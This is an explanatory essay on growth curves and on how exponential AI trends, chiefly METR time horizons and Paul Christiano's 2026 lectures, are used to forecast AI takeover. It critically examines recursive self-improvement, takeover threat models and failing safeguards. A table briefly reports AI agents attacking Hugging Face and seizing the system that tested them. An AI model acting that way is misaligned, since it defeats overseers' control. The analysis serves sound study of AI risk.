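# How exponential trends are used to forecast rapid AI catastrophe, and how to judge the forecasts

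## Exponential growth, Moore's law and the other curves a forecaster needs

Some researchers argue that if measured trends in artificial intelligence (AI) continue at their recent pace, they will lead to catastrophe within a few years. The Mother Jones article *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (November 2026) collected several such warnings and added that many of their premises remain hotly contested. Each warning depends on how fast some quantity has grown so far and what shape its growth curve will take from here. The usual comparison is with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years.

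### Three growth curves

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by a constant percentage per unit of time, so that each doubling takes equally long. The time it takes to double is its doubling time. If the quantity starts at x₀ and its doubling time is T, then after a time t it stands at

x(t) = x₀ · 2^(t/T)

The value at any later time is the starting value doubled once for each doubling time that has passed. The amount added in each period keeps rising because it is a fixed percentage of a growing total.

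In hyperbolic growth the doubling time keeps shrinking. The simplest version is

x(t) = x₀ · D / (D − t)

where D is the date at which the denominator reaches zero. In words: multiply the starting value by the whole span up to D and divide by the time still left. Whenever half of the remaining time has passed, the quantity has doubled. Each doubling therefore takes half as long as the one before it, and infinitely many of them fit in before D. No real quantity becomes infinite, so a hyperbola that fits past data must stop fitting at some point before D. The formula gives no hint of how long before.

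An S-curve, also called sigmoid or logistic growth, looks exponential at first, passes an inflection point and levels off. With a ceiling K and an early growth rate k, its formula is

x(t) = K / (1 + (K/x₀ − 1) · e^(−kt))

where e is the constant 2.718. In words: percentage growth falls in proportion to the room left under the ceiling. The inflection point lies at half the ceiling, and there the quantity adds more per period than at any other time.

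The three curves differ in how growth per unit of time depends on the current value x. It is proportional to x in exponential growth, to x² in hyperbolic growth, and to x · (1 − x/K) in logistic growth. The table shows all three starting at 1, with parameters that make each grow by 10% in the first period (D = 11 for the hyperbolic curve, K = 3 and k ≈ 0.147 for the logistic curve).

| Period | Exponential | Hyperbolic | S-curve |
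|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.22 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 1.38 | 1.31 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 1.57 | 1.42 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.83 | 1.53 |
| 6 | 1.77 | 2.20 | 1.64 |
| 7 | 1.95 | 2.75 | 1.75 |
| 8 | 2.14 | 3.67 | 1.85 |
| 9 | 2.36 | 5.50 | 1.95 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 11.00 | 2.05 |

Up to period 3, a 5% measurement error would hide the differences between the curves. By period 10, the hyperbola is more than four times as high as the exponential and one period from infinity, while the S-curve is approaching a ceiling of 3.

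### Doubling times

On an ordinary chart, an exponential looks nearly flat and then nearly vertical, and the point where it seems to take off depends only on how the author scaled the axis. Forecasters therefore prefer a logarithmic vertical axis, on which equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. On this axis, exponential growth is a straight line, hyperbolic growth bends upward, and an S-curve starts out almost straight and then flattens. The best-known AI chart plots the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system completes at a stated success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes to do the work. This chart also has a logarithmic axis, so a straight line on it means exponential progress (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

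The doubling time of an exponential trend is the time between two points on the fitted line divided by the number of doublings between them. The number of doublings is the base-2 logarithm of the later value divided by the earlier one. For example, in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) made the forecast that became Moore's law. He put the most economical chip of his day at 50 components and expected 65,000 by 1975. That is a 1,300-fold increase, or 10.3 doublings, in 120 months, which gives a doubling time of 11.6 months.

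A doubling time of m months converts to a yearly growth factor like this:

yearly factor = 2^(12/m)

A quantity that doubles every 24 months, the pace of Moore's law, grows by a factor of 2^0.5, or 1.41, each year. METR (2026), a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that the time horizon doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025, which is a factor of 2^1.71, or 3.3, each year. METR also said in its original report that progress might have sped up in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months. A doubling time of 3.6 months, which is within that range, gives a factor of 2^3.33, or 10, each year. Over five years, the three paces multiply the starting value by 5.7, 380 and about 104,000.

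Percentages need some care, because "31% a year" can be a continuous rate, applied at every instant as the quantity grows, or a rate compounded once a year. Mollick (2006), in a history of Moore's law, reports that the density of memory chips improved by 31% a year, "or a doubling around every 26 months". The two figures roughly agree if the rate is continuous. With annual compounding, a 26-month doubling time means growth of 38% a year.

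### What Moore observed, and why it lasted

Gordon Moore directed research and development at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor when he made his forecast. He drew his line through just five data points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. He plotted an economic quantity, the number of components per chip at which each component cost least. Putting more components on a piece of silicon spread its cost over more of them, but it also raised the share of defective chips. Moore saw the cheapest number double roughly every year. He expected the pace to hold for at least ten years and called the longer term "a bit more uncertain". He knew of no scientific obstacle to raising the share of working chips, and wrote that "only the engineering effort is needed".

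Ten years later Moore, by then at Intel, split the trend into its causes. Yearly doubling implied about a 65,000-fold increase since 1959. Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, credited larger chips with a factor of 20 and finer lines with a factor of about 32. He attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to what he called circuit and device cleverness, chiefly using more of the chip for components and less for the isolation and wiring between them. This was the largest contribution, but it was about to run out because little space was left to reclaim. Moore expected at most another factor of four from it. Since he saw no near limit to chip size or line width, he expected growth to continue, with the doubling time lengthening to about two years by the end of the decade. Doubling every two years gives 32-fold growth over ten years, compared with 1,024-fold for yearly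 doubling.

Moore had based his revision on a new kind of memory chip, which then failed in the market because natural background radiation disturbed it. Mollick recounts that growth slowed almost at once instead of over five years, so Moore predicted the new slope correctly but overestimated the component counts. Mollick also found that Moore's chart has no points for 1965 to 1968, because Moore could find no products in those years that came near the limit of what was possible. Robert Noyce, his Intel co-founder, left out that qualification when he reprinted the chart in two widely read articles in 1977, and readers came away believing that growth had been uninterrupted for nearly two decades.

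The trend continued after that in large part because it was profitable. Moore had written in 1975 that manufacturers could keep reducing defects as long as the economic gain justified the effort, and it did. Mollick describes the demand for memory chips as almost bottomless, and says foreign competition played a critical part in keeping up the pace. Firms also planned their production schedules around the expected doubling, which helped make the forecast come true. Makers of memory chips worked on finer lines and makers of processors on larger chips, and each could use the other's advances.

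The techniques behind the smooth curve of Moore's law changed repeatedly. By the late 1970s the industry had used at least 11 logic families (ways of building a chip's basic circuits), and nearly every one had a flaw that made it unusable beyond a certain complexity. Engineers expected photolithography, which prints circuit patterns with light, to reach its limit by the mid-1980s, and some firms spent heavily on replacements, but steady refinement kept it in use long afterwards. The quantity being plotted also changed, from components at minimum cost to the density of memory chips and later to the speed of processors. Mollick concludes that Moore's law is "a number of different laws that have replaced each other in succession".

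Unlike a law of nature, Moore's law depended on customers continuing to buy, firms continuing to invest and engineers finding each new technique in time. Intel's *Press Kit* describes it as an observation and an extrapolation from an emerging trend. Moore's law shows that an industry can sustain exponential growth for decades, even as it exhausts one method after another, but it gives no reason to expect the same of another industry unless similar conditions hold there.

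Popular accounts tend to leave out these details. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* asks what would happen if METR's curve kept rising as Moore's did, and describes Moore's law as a yearly doubling that held for more than 50 years. Doubling every year for 50 years would multiply the number of transistors on a chip by about a million billion, while doubling every two years would multiply it by about 34 million.

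### Fast growth, accelerating growth and sudden harm

Exponential growth does not by itself imply an explosion. In 2018, the computer scientist Edward Felten illustrated this with a savings account that pays 1% interest, in a post on the blog of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP). The balance grows exponentially, doubling about every 70 years, but the account's owner never experiences a "wealth explosion".

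Felten addressed the obvious objection that 1% is slow. By his figures, computing power grew by about 60% a year, doubling every 18 months, and improved roughly ten-billion-fold in all. He called that "a big deal" but wrote that the effect on society and the economy was more gradual. His explanation is that people value computing power for the things they can turn it into, such as better health, and each further doubling adds less to them. Computer chess is an example. Felten measured playing strength on the Elo scale, where a lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64% against the weaker side. Strength rose in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years, while the computing power and the efficiency of the algorithms behind it both grew exponentially.

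Felten's argument is stronger when the growing quantity is an input, like computing power, than when it already measures what a system can do. The growth rate also matters: the savings account takes almost 1,400 years to grow a millionfold, while a quantity that doubles every 24 months takes 40 years and one that doubles every 3.6 months takes six. If a dangerous level of capability exists somewhere along the curve, a fast exponential can reach it before institutions have time to adjust, even without an explosion in the mathematical sense.

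Fast, accelerating and hyperbolic growth are easy to confuse. Fast growth means a short doubling time, which a forecaster can check by measuring the slope of the line on a logarithmic chart. Accelerating growth means a shrinking doubling time, so the line bends upward. One bend is not enough to establish hyperbolic growth, which requires the doubling time to keep shrinking. A trend that goes from doubling every seven months to doubling every 3.6 months and then stays there is exponential both before and after the change. Continued shrinking needs a cause, and the usual candidate is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their own successors.

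A growth curve alone doesn't show whether harm will be sudden. A river that rises by a steady centimetre an hour floods a town all at once when it tops the levee, even though its growth is linear. Computing power grew exponentially for decades but, according to Felten, changed society gradually. To predict a catastrophe from a curve, a forecaster also needs a threshold and a reason why crossing it would do damage that people cannot contain or reverse.

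A single warning can contain all of these claims. Mother Jones quotes Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, as saying that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year. That is a claim about speed. Her next claim is conditional on acceleration. She expects that "if we go through this feedback loop", the resulting systems could quickly develop new weapons and easily overpower human civilisation. The slope of a trend line is not evidence that they could do either.

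## Setting out the argument and finding its premises

Warnings about AI often compare its growth to that of computer chips, a nuclear chain reaction, or a pandemic in its first weeks. Each comparison implies several claims about AI, and a reader who accepts the comparison accepts them all. The first step in testing a warning is therefore to identify the comparison and list what would have to be true of AI for it to hold. A fourth form of the argument extrapolates trends in AI itself instead of using a comparison, but it also has unstated premises.

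### Computer hardware

The oldest form of the argument predicts the future of technology from the growth curve of a physical quantity. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces it to the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 worked from the doubling rate of coal extraction. Adams generalised that rate into a "Law of Acceleration", later applied the law to human thought, and expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. His prediction depended on extending the law from coal to thought, which figures about coal could not justify.

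Later versions of the argument are about computer chips instead of coal. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, predicted in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Fisher and Severini find three mechanisms in Vinge's paper: technology keeps accelerating, intelligent machines set off an explosion of further intelligence, and the desire for competitive advantage keeps anyone from holding back. The third mechanism is a claim about how people behave, so data on transistor counts can't confirm it.

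In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000), Bill Joy, then chief scientist at the computer maker Sun Microsystems, expected machines to be a million times as powerful by 2030 as the personal computers of his day. A million-fold increase is about 20 doublings, so he assumed that computing power would double every 18 months for thirty years. Joy also described how harm could follow, which most hardware arguments leave out. Robots, engineered organisms and tiny machines might copy themselves, so the harm from a single accident or malicious act could spread without further effort.

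The inventor Ray Kurzweil tried to explain why the growth should last. His "Law of Accelerating Returns" concedes that every technology follows an S-curve and levels off. But it argues that each technology builds on the one before, and that the succession of ever steeper S-curves adds up to steady exponential growth. The history of chip-making fits this description fairly well. However, the law sets no date by which the next curve must begin, so a forecaster who sees a plateau can always say that a new technology is on its way.

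Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil used, thinks Kurzweil has mistaken the middle of one large S-curve for an exponential. Kurzweil replied that they disagree only about how long the levelling-off will take. Modis' own method can err in the opposite direction, because a forecaster who fits an S-curve must guess the ceiling. In 2005 he expected internet use to settle at around 72%, but Fisher and Severini point out that it has since reached about 92% in the United States.

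Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, gave a more economic account in *The Coming Wave* (2023), citing demand, production costs and the incentives of inventors and executives. These factors are useful because an outsider can check them. If costs stopped falling or customers stopped buying, the growth would lose what sustains it. In Fisher and Severini's reading, though, Suleyman treats exponential growth as beyond doubt and sometimes as a property of technology itself.

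Moore's law is a fair precedent for steady growth that outlasts any single technique. It also applies directly to AI developers, because they buy the chips it describes. The link between computing power and what a system can do with it is much weaker, as in Felten's chess example. Forecasters also cannot use a hardware trend to date the arrival of superhuman AI without knowing how much computing power it requires, which Vinge and Joy had to assume.

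### Chain reactions

In the second form, the growth comes from AI designing better AI. I. J. Good, a British statistician, set out this argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design even better ones. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

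The conclusion needs one more premise, about how large each improvement is. Suppose the first machine's design work yields a gain of one unit and each later generation yields half the previous gain. The gains are then 1, ½, ¼ and so on, and their sum stays below 2 no matter how many generations follow. If every generation adds one unit, capability grows linearly with each generation. If each gain is larger than the last by a fixed percentage, growth is exponential, and if each generation also takes less time than the last, growth is faster than exponential. Good's definition allows all of these cases.

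Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, compared AI self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). In a reactor, k is the average number of new fissions that each fission triggers. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. The first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942, ran at k = 1.0006, and its neutron intensity doubled about every two minutes. The slow pace of the years of research before it was no guide to the speed of the reaction. For the same reason, Yudkowsky warned against judging the speed of a self-improving AI by the speed of AI research.

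This is a sound warning that, near a threshold, a small change in one number can decide whether a process dies out or runs away. But Fermi could measure his threshold. His team counted neutrons as they stacked the layers of graphite and uranium, and calculated in advance which layer would make the pile critical. They also had control rods that absorbed neutrons and stopped the reaction. AI researchers have no comparable way to measure a threshold and no agreed mechanism for stopping.

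The closest equivalent to k in AI research is the feedback strength r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is above 1, fully automating the research makes progress accelerate. Economists and AI researchers have to infer r from past data on effort and results, which is much less precise than counting neutrons. If k stays slightly above 1, a reactor's power grows exponentially with a constant doubling time, whereas r above 1 implies doubling times that keep shrinking. With r below 1, AI progress would continue more and more slowly, while a chain reaction with k below 1 dies out.

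### Epidemics, and how people misjudge them

Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, compared AI to Covid-19 in *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again* (September 2025). Early in 2020, many people dismissed the pandemic because case numbers were still small, although the growth rate already implied that they would soon be large. Schrittwieser thought that commentators who called AI progress stalled were making the same mistake. He extended the measured trends and predicted that models would work on their own for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026, and that at least one would match human experts in many industries by the end of that year.

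Marc Warner, who runs the British AI firm Faculty, drew the same comparison for business readers in *Like Covid, we ignore AI exponentials at our peril*. He took METR's seven-month doubling time and a starting point of two-hour tasks, and concluded that AI could handle month-long projects within five to seven years. A working month is about 167 hours, or 6.4 doublings from two hours, so the trend alone would take only 3.7 years. Warner added that the forecast suits well-defined tasks with plenty of data and depends on continued heavy spending on computing and energy. He was writing about the automation of office work and made no claim about catastrophe.

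Epidemiologists know why cases multiply, what limits the growth, and how to stop it sooner. Each infected person infects R others on average, so the number of new cases is multiplied by R with every round of infection. Growth slows as the virus runs out of people to infect, and with R = 3, new cases start to fall once two thirds of the population are immune. They fall sooner if people cut their contacts by more than two thirds, because R then drops below 1.

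AI progress has no such mechanism. To get from a model that can do one-hour tasks to one that can do two-hour tasks, developers need more chips, more data and better methods, and the trend can break if any of these runs short. Nobody knows where the upper limit is. An epidemic curve also tracks something very close to the harm itself, since a fairly stable share of infections lead to hospital admission and officials know how many beds they have. METR's curve tracks the length of tasks that models can do, and there is no agreed length at which tasks become dangerous.

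The comparison does hold for the timing of a response. When a quantity doubles quickly, waiting for clear evidence of danger can mean acting too late, whatever drives the growth. If a legislature needs two years to pass a law and the time horizon doubles every seven months, the horizon will be about 11 times as long when the law takes effect as it was when drafting began.

Psychologists have found that people tend to misjudge exponential growth. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to extrapolate exponentially growing series, shown as numbers or graphs, by intuition. It was not unusual for two thirds of the participants to give estimates below 10% of the correct value. In the series 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, for example, each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the number five steps later is roughly 22,000. An estimate below 10%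 of that would be under 2,200. The errors were larger when the growth rate was higher, and explaining exponential growth to the participants did not improve their estimates.

In three studies of Americans at the end of March 2020, Joris Lammers and colleagues found that people also tended to picture the spread of the coronavirus as linear (*Correcting Misperceptions of Exponential Coronavirus Growth Increases Support for Social Distancing*, 2020). Unlike in the 1975 study, instructions could reduce the error, and participants who received them became more willing to support distancing.

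These findings can explain why a public or a government stays calm too long, but they are not evidence that AI will keep growing exponentially. Wagenaar and Sagaria generated their series from a formula, so there was a correct answer, which the participants missed. Whether AI follows such a formula is in dispute. Someone who expects the curve to flatten may be making the same error as the participants, or may have good reason to think that money or electricity will run short, and only evidence about money and electricity can settle which. Even an exponential extrapolation done correctly can give a false forecast. Extending the growth in COVID-19 cases of March 2020 for another year would have predicted more infections than there are people.

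### Extrapolating AI itself: Christiano's lectures

The fourth form of the argument does not rely on chips, neutrons or viruses. Its fullest recent statement comes from Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training technique that made ChatGPT possible. He gave three lectures in Toronto on 9–11 November 2026, which the AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures 2026* (2026) lists under the themes of alignment, oversight and coordination. Christiano had joined the OpenAI Foundation's board two months earlier but spoke for himself.

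In the transcript that Christiano and Wiblin published, he began with his conclusion that "there is a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth as humans do today, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as powerless as a single person trying to stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die. He said much of the risk lies towards the end of the three years or later, but he also sees meaningful risk in the next six to 12 months.

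Christiano's evidence starts with the long trend. BetaKit (2026), a Canadian technology news site, reports that he said in the second lecture that, if progress from 2018 to today is any indication, the world could in four years have billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything and think far faster. The forecast extends an eight-year record by four years, which is modest by the standards of this literature. Its weak point is that nobody has been measuring progress since 2018 on a scale that includes "better than the best humans at everything", so Christiano must judge how close today's systems are to that level.

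As evidence of recent progress, he cited a Center for AI Safety benchmark of freelance jobs that take about ten hours each. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), he said that AI systems completed fewer than 2% of these jobs acceptably a year ago and now complete around 40%. That is more than a twentyfold rise, or at least 4.3 doublings in twelve months. The completion rate cannot keep rising this fast, because one more doubling would bring it to about 80% and it cannot exceed 100%. The figures show that AI systems can now do many jobs they recently could not, but they don't provide a growth rate that can be extrapolated to 2029.

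Christiano was more impressed by AI's progress in mathematics. He argued that AI produced more mathematical advances in October 2026 than the field had seen in the previous decade, and asked what would happen if machine learning advanced as quickly. He acknowledged that machine learning is messier than mathematics and depends more on scarce computing power. But it also attracts far more money and attention, because AI companies want above all to automate their own research. Checking a proof doesn't require a training run, whereas testing a new training method usually does, so the comparison is weakest where experiments are expensive.

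The last part of his argument is that AI progress has, he believes, already begun to accelerate. He thinks recent data from Anthropic and METR fit a rough doubling in its speed within the past six to 12 months, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026). Infobae adds that three METR researchers spent weeks at Anthropic going through private records and reached a similar conclusion, but could not publish what they had seen. Outsiders have only noisy public benchmarks and METR's word that the private figures agree with them.

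Christiano's three-year window depends on this acceleration continuing. If progress continued at its past pace, he would expect vastly superhuman systems in about four years, too late for a takeover within three unless weaker systems could carry one out. His argument relies on recursive self-improvement to bring that date forward. In September, Raj reported in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that Christiano thinks fully automated AI research could bring more algorithmic progress in six months than the field has made since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared almost a decade ago. That would be a speed-up of nearly twenty times, whereas he reports seeing a twofold speed-up so far. He called the evidence for the larger effect uncertain, and according to Mint's *After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire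 Paul Christiano warns AI*, he expects full automation in anywhere from several months to several years.

In the second lecture, BetaKit reports, he said that the current pace could not go on indefinitely but that there was "really no evidence" of a slowdown within four years. He thought another ten years of progress reasonably likely. A lack of evidence is informative only to the extent that a coming slowdown would show in advance, and on an S-curve it barely would. If a quantity on such a curve at first doubles every seven months, its doubling time will have lengthened only to 7.8 months by the time it reaches a tenth of its ceiling. Measurement error could easily hide that change, yet the inflection point is then just 22 months away. A smooth trend line therefore cannot rule out a slowdown within four years, but evidence about the inputs might, for instance if chips, power and funding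 for those years were already secure.

### Christiano's probabilities

Christiano told the Toronto audience that there is no quantitative model for a takeover and no reference class, meaning no set of similar past cases from which to take a starting probability. He said that any figure is "an expression of someone's subjective opinion". He has still given several figures, in answer to different questions.

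Infobae, citing the technology site Gizmodo, reports that his earliest estimates, from September, were a 4% chance of a catastrophic loss of control within one year and a 15% chance within three, and that he described both as personal judgements. In the first lecture he said that if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, a takeover would be "something like a coin flip". A week later, he said on a podcast that the risk for the coming year was closer to 10% than to 1% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

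| Date (2026) | Event | Period | Condition | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | Catastrophic loss of control | 1 year | None reported | 4% |
| September | Catastrophic loss of control | 3 years | None reported | 15% |
| 9 November | AI takeover | 3 years | Realistic policy responses | "High", no figure |
| 9 November | AI takeover | None given | Fastest and easiest development | About 50% |
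| 10 November | Sustained acceleration of AI progress | None reported | None reported | About two thirds, up from 50% two months earlier |
| 16 November | AI takeover | 1 year | None stated | "More like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" |
| 16 November | AI takeover | 1 year | Full speed, without precautions that slow developers down | Significantly more than 10% |
| 16 November | Superintelligence | 1 year | No slowdown | About one third |

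A forecast's conditions and period can easily change in retelling. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports Christiano's coin-flip estimate of 50% as a risk "in the next three years", but in the transcript he gave no period. He made the estimate conditional on the fastest possible development, and said that he hoped and expected the true probability to be lower.

Christiano's estimate may have risen sharply between September, when he gave 4%, and November, when he said "more like 10% than 1%". He named the mathematics results and the news from Anthropic as large updates. But the November phrase is a statement about orders of magnitude, and 4% already fits it, because the midpoint between 1% and 10% on a ratio scale is about 3%.

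In November he gave superintelligence a one-in-three chance within a year if nobody slows down. He wrote in September that he would expect humanity to lose control of a superintelligence built without more robust alignment, meaning better ways to make an AI pursue the goals people intend. Together, the two judgements imply a takeover risk somewhat below one third if nobody slows down, which agrees with his other November figure, "significantly more than 10%". This agreement shows only that his opinions are coherent. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, the page for the podcast, gives no calculation for the one-in-three figure.

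### The charge of inevitability

Fisher and Severini, of Georgetown University's Department of Government, object to arguments of this kind on historical grounds. They call people who expect AI to transform society "transformationalists" and distinguish strong ones from weak ones. Strong transformationalists, such as Vinge and Kurzweil, think the transformation is inevitable. Vinge wrote in 1983 that the process that would cause it "cannot yet be predicted" and was "not important". Fisher and Severini argue that such writers treat a pattern in past data as a force that drives history, and leave out the choices of firms, governments and voters.

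They add that the belief can help bring about what it predicts. If companies and countries think superhuman AI is coming anyway, each has a reason to get there first, and the resulting race speeds up development. Moore's law worked partly this way, since chip makers planned their schedules around it.

The best reply is the weak version of the argument, which Fisher and Severini themselves credit to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom wrote in 2009 that the outcome depends on present trends continuing and on superintelligence being technically feasible. He thought both conditions were likely but not certain. An argument in this form claims only that an outcome would follow if certain conditions held, not that it is destined, and critics can dispute each condition. Christiano's version is also conditional. He said the risk depends on what people do, gave a different estimate for reckless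 development, and called on companies to stop improving their algorithms until they have better security, which would be pointless advice if the outcome were fixed.

Fisher and Severini doubt that the weak version avoids this criticism so easily. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom set aside the arguments of Vinge and Kurzweil and relied on surveys of experts. But about 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had organised, and many of them may have absorbed the older ideas. This is a good reason to distrust the surveys, but it matters less to a case that rests on measurements, because how people came to believe in a doubling time doesn't affect the doubling time itself. Sceptics who see a natural S-curve in every process, as Modis does, are also reading a pattern into history.

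### Five premises

Without the comparisons, all four forms of the argument rest on the same five premises. First, the quantity that is growing tracks an ability that people have reason to fear. Second, the trend continues long enough to reach a dangerous level. Third, AI systems add to the trend by speeding up the work of building their successors. Fourth, very capable systems could overpower the people and institutions opposing them. Fifth, laws, security and methods of control arrive too late or do not work. The table gives Christiano's support for each premise and the kind of finding that would count against it.

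| Premise | Christiano's evidence | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The measure matters | AI systems complete 40% of ten-hour freelance jobs; October's mathematics results | Scores keep rising while AI systems do no better at real work |
| The trend continues | Progress since 2018; no sign of a slowdown | The doubling time lengthens over several generations of models, or a necessary input runs short |
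| Feedback adds to it | The pace of progress has roughly doubled; automated research could multiply it further | AI does a growing share of the research, but progress gets no faster |
| Capability becomes power to harm | OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face and took over the system that was testing them | Highly capable systems keep failing against well-defended targets |
| Safeguards lag | Unskilled intruders got inside OpenAI and Anthropic; no single method of control has better than even odds of working on a superintelligence | Developers reliably catch and correct dangerous behaviour as models improve |

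Each of the three comparisons supports one premise best and gives little support to others. Hardware history supports the premise that a trend will continue, the chain reaction illustrates feedback, and the epidemic shows how a response can come too late. Unlike most of the hardware writers, Joy described how the harm would happen. Christiano addresses all five premises and devotes part of his second lecture to how a takeover might succeed.

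The argument fails if any of the other four premises is false, but without feedback a fast enough trend could still reach a dangerous level, only later. The date in a forecast is therefore a good guide to how much the forecast depends on feedback. Christiano's estimate for the next twelve months depends on it, but his four-year extrapolation does not, so a reader who accepts the trend but doubts the feedback should reject the twelve-month estimate and still take the four-year one seriously.

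The premises also affect one another. Faster progress leaves less time to build defences, so evidence for feedback makes it more likely that safeguards will lag. Christiano thinks repairing security at the AI companies would take months, possibly six to 12. The companies have time to do that several times if dangerous systems are four years away, but may not have time to do it once if the systems are one year away.

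## Checking what the trend measures

Many quantities connected with AI have grown exponentially, including the number of chips, company spending on them and the length of tasks models complete. Few of these measure anything dangerous in itself. A forecaster who uses one to draw a conclusion about another has to show how the two are related.

### Inputs, efficiency and outputs

Inputs are what developers use to build AI, such as chips, money and training compute (the total number of calculations used to train a model). Efficiency is how much developers get out of a given input, for example how small a model can be and still solve a certain problem. Outputs are what the finished systems can do. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) compared the pace of several such quantities with Moore's law in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, and the table includes three of their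 estimates.

| Quantity | Kind | Pace | What one step means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip (Moore's law) | Input | Doubles every 24 months | A chip holds twice as many transistors |
| Training compute of leading models | Input | Doubles every 5–6 months (2010–2024) | Developers use twice as many calculations to train a model |
| Smallest model that solves a given hard problem | Efficiency | Halves every 3 months | Developers get the same result from a model half the size |
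| Time horizon | Output | Doubles every 7 months | Models complete tasks that take a person twice as long |

If training compute doubles every 5.5 months, it grows about 4.5-fold a year, compared with 1.4-fold under Moore's law. Developers made up much of the difference by buying more chips and running them for longer. The compute trend could therefore end because budgets stop growing, even if chips keep improving at the same rate.

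Output trends already contain the effects of growing inputs and rising efficiency. Someone who starts from a seven-month doubling of the time horizon and then adds growth for larger data centres counts their effect twice, unless data centres will grow faster than they did while METR collected its data.

Some output measures have no doubling time. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines the results of many benchmarks into one score per model. Epoch uses a statistical model to estimate each AI model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so it can compare AI models that never took the same test. The zero point is arbitrary, as on the Fahrenheit scale, so only differences between scores are meaningful. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam reports that among the models METR has tested, about five ECI points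 corresponded to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. A steady rise of 15 points a year would then correspond to an eightfold rise in the horizon each year, so the same progress would be linear on one scale and exponential on the other.

### What more computing power buys

Neil Thompson, who studies computing and innovation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and his colleagues examined what computing power had contributed to chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. They found that exponential increases in computing power bought roughly linear gains in performance. With C for computing power and P for performance, the relationship is

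P = a + b · log₂ C

where a and b are constants that differ from field to field. Each doubling of computing power adds the same amount b. Ten such gains take about a thousand times as much computing power, and another ten take a thousand times as much again.

The philosopher David Thorstad uses this finding against the idea of an intelligence explosion. He argues that intelligence need not grow exponentially even if computing power does, because performance in these fields has grown much more slowly than the hardware behind it. Like Felten's argument about computing power, this objection applies to forecasts based on transistor counts but not to those based on a measure of output.

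Whether performance looks linear also depends on the unit. On the Elo scale that Felten used for chess, a player who leads by 400 can expect to win 91% of the points in a match, so a few steady gains turn an even contest into a lopsided one. Intelligence has no natural unit, so whether it grows linearly or exponentially depends on the scale someone picks. Forecasters can still ask whether a system can break into a power company's network, because the answer doesn't depend on the scale.

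### How METR arrives at a time horizon

To calculate time horizons, METR needed tasks that varied widely in difficulty, mostly in software. As Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains, no single benchmark was both easy enough for GPT-2, which could barely produce a coherent paragraph, and hard enough for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could write complex programs. METR therefore combined three benchmarks. One has 66 single-step tasks that take a software developer 1 to 30 seconds. Another, RE-Bench, has problems on which most human experts can make progress in eight hours. The third, HCAST, covers much of the range in between.

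METR records how long skilled people take to attempt the same tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reports that METR averages the times of the successful attempts and treats the result as exact. For tasks that nobody completed, METR uses an estimate. It then ranks the tasks' difficulty by these times, assuming that a task that takes people an hour is harder than one that takes a minute.

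METR next runs each AI model on the tasks and fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures. This curve has the same mathematical form as an S-curve of growth, but it describes how the success rate falls as tasks get longer. It does not imply that progress will level off. For a task that takes a person a time t, the model's estimated chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β · log₂(h/t)))

where h is the model's 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. In words: count the doublings between the task's length and the model's horizon, and the chance of success depends on that number alone. If t equals h, the chance is exactly 50%.

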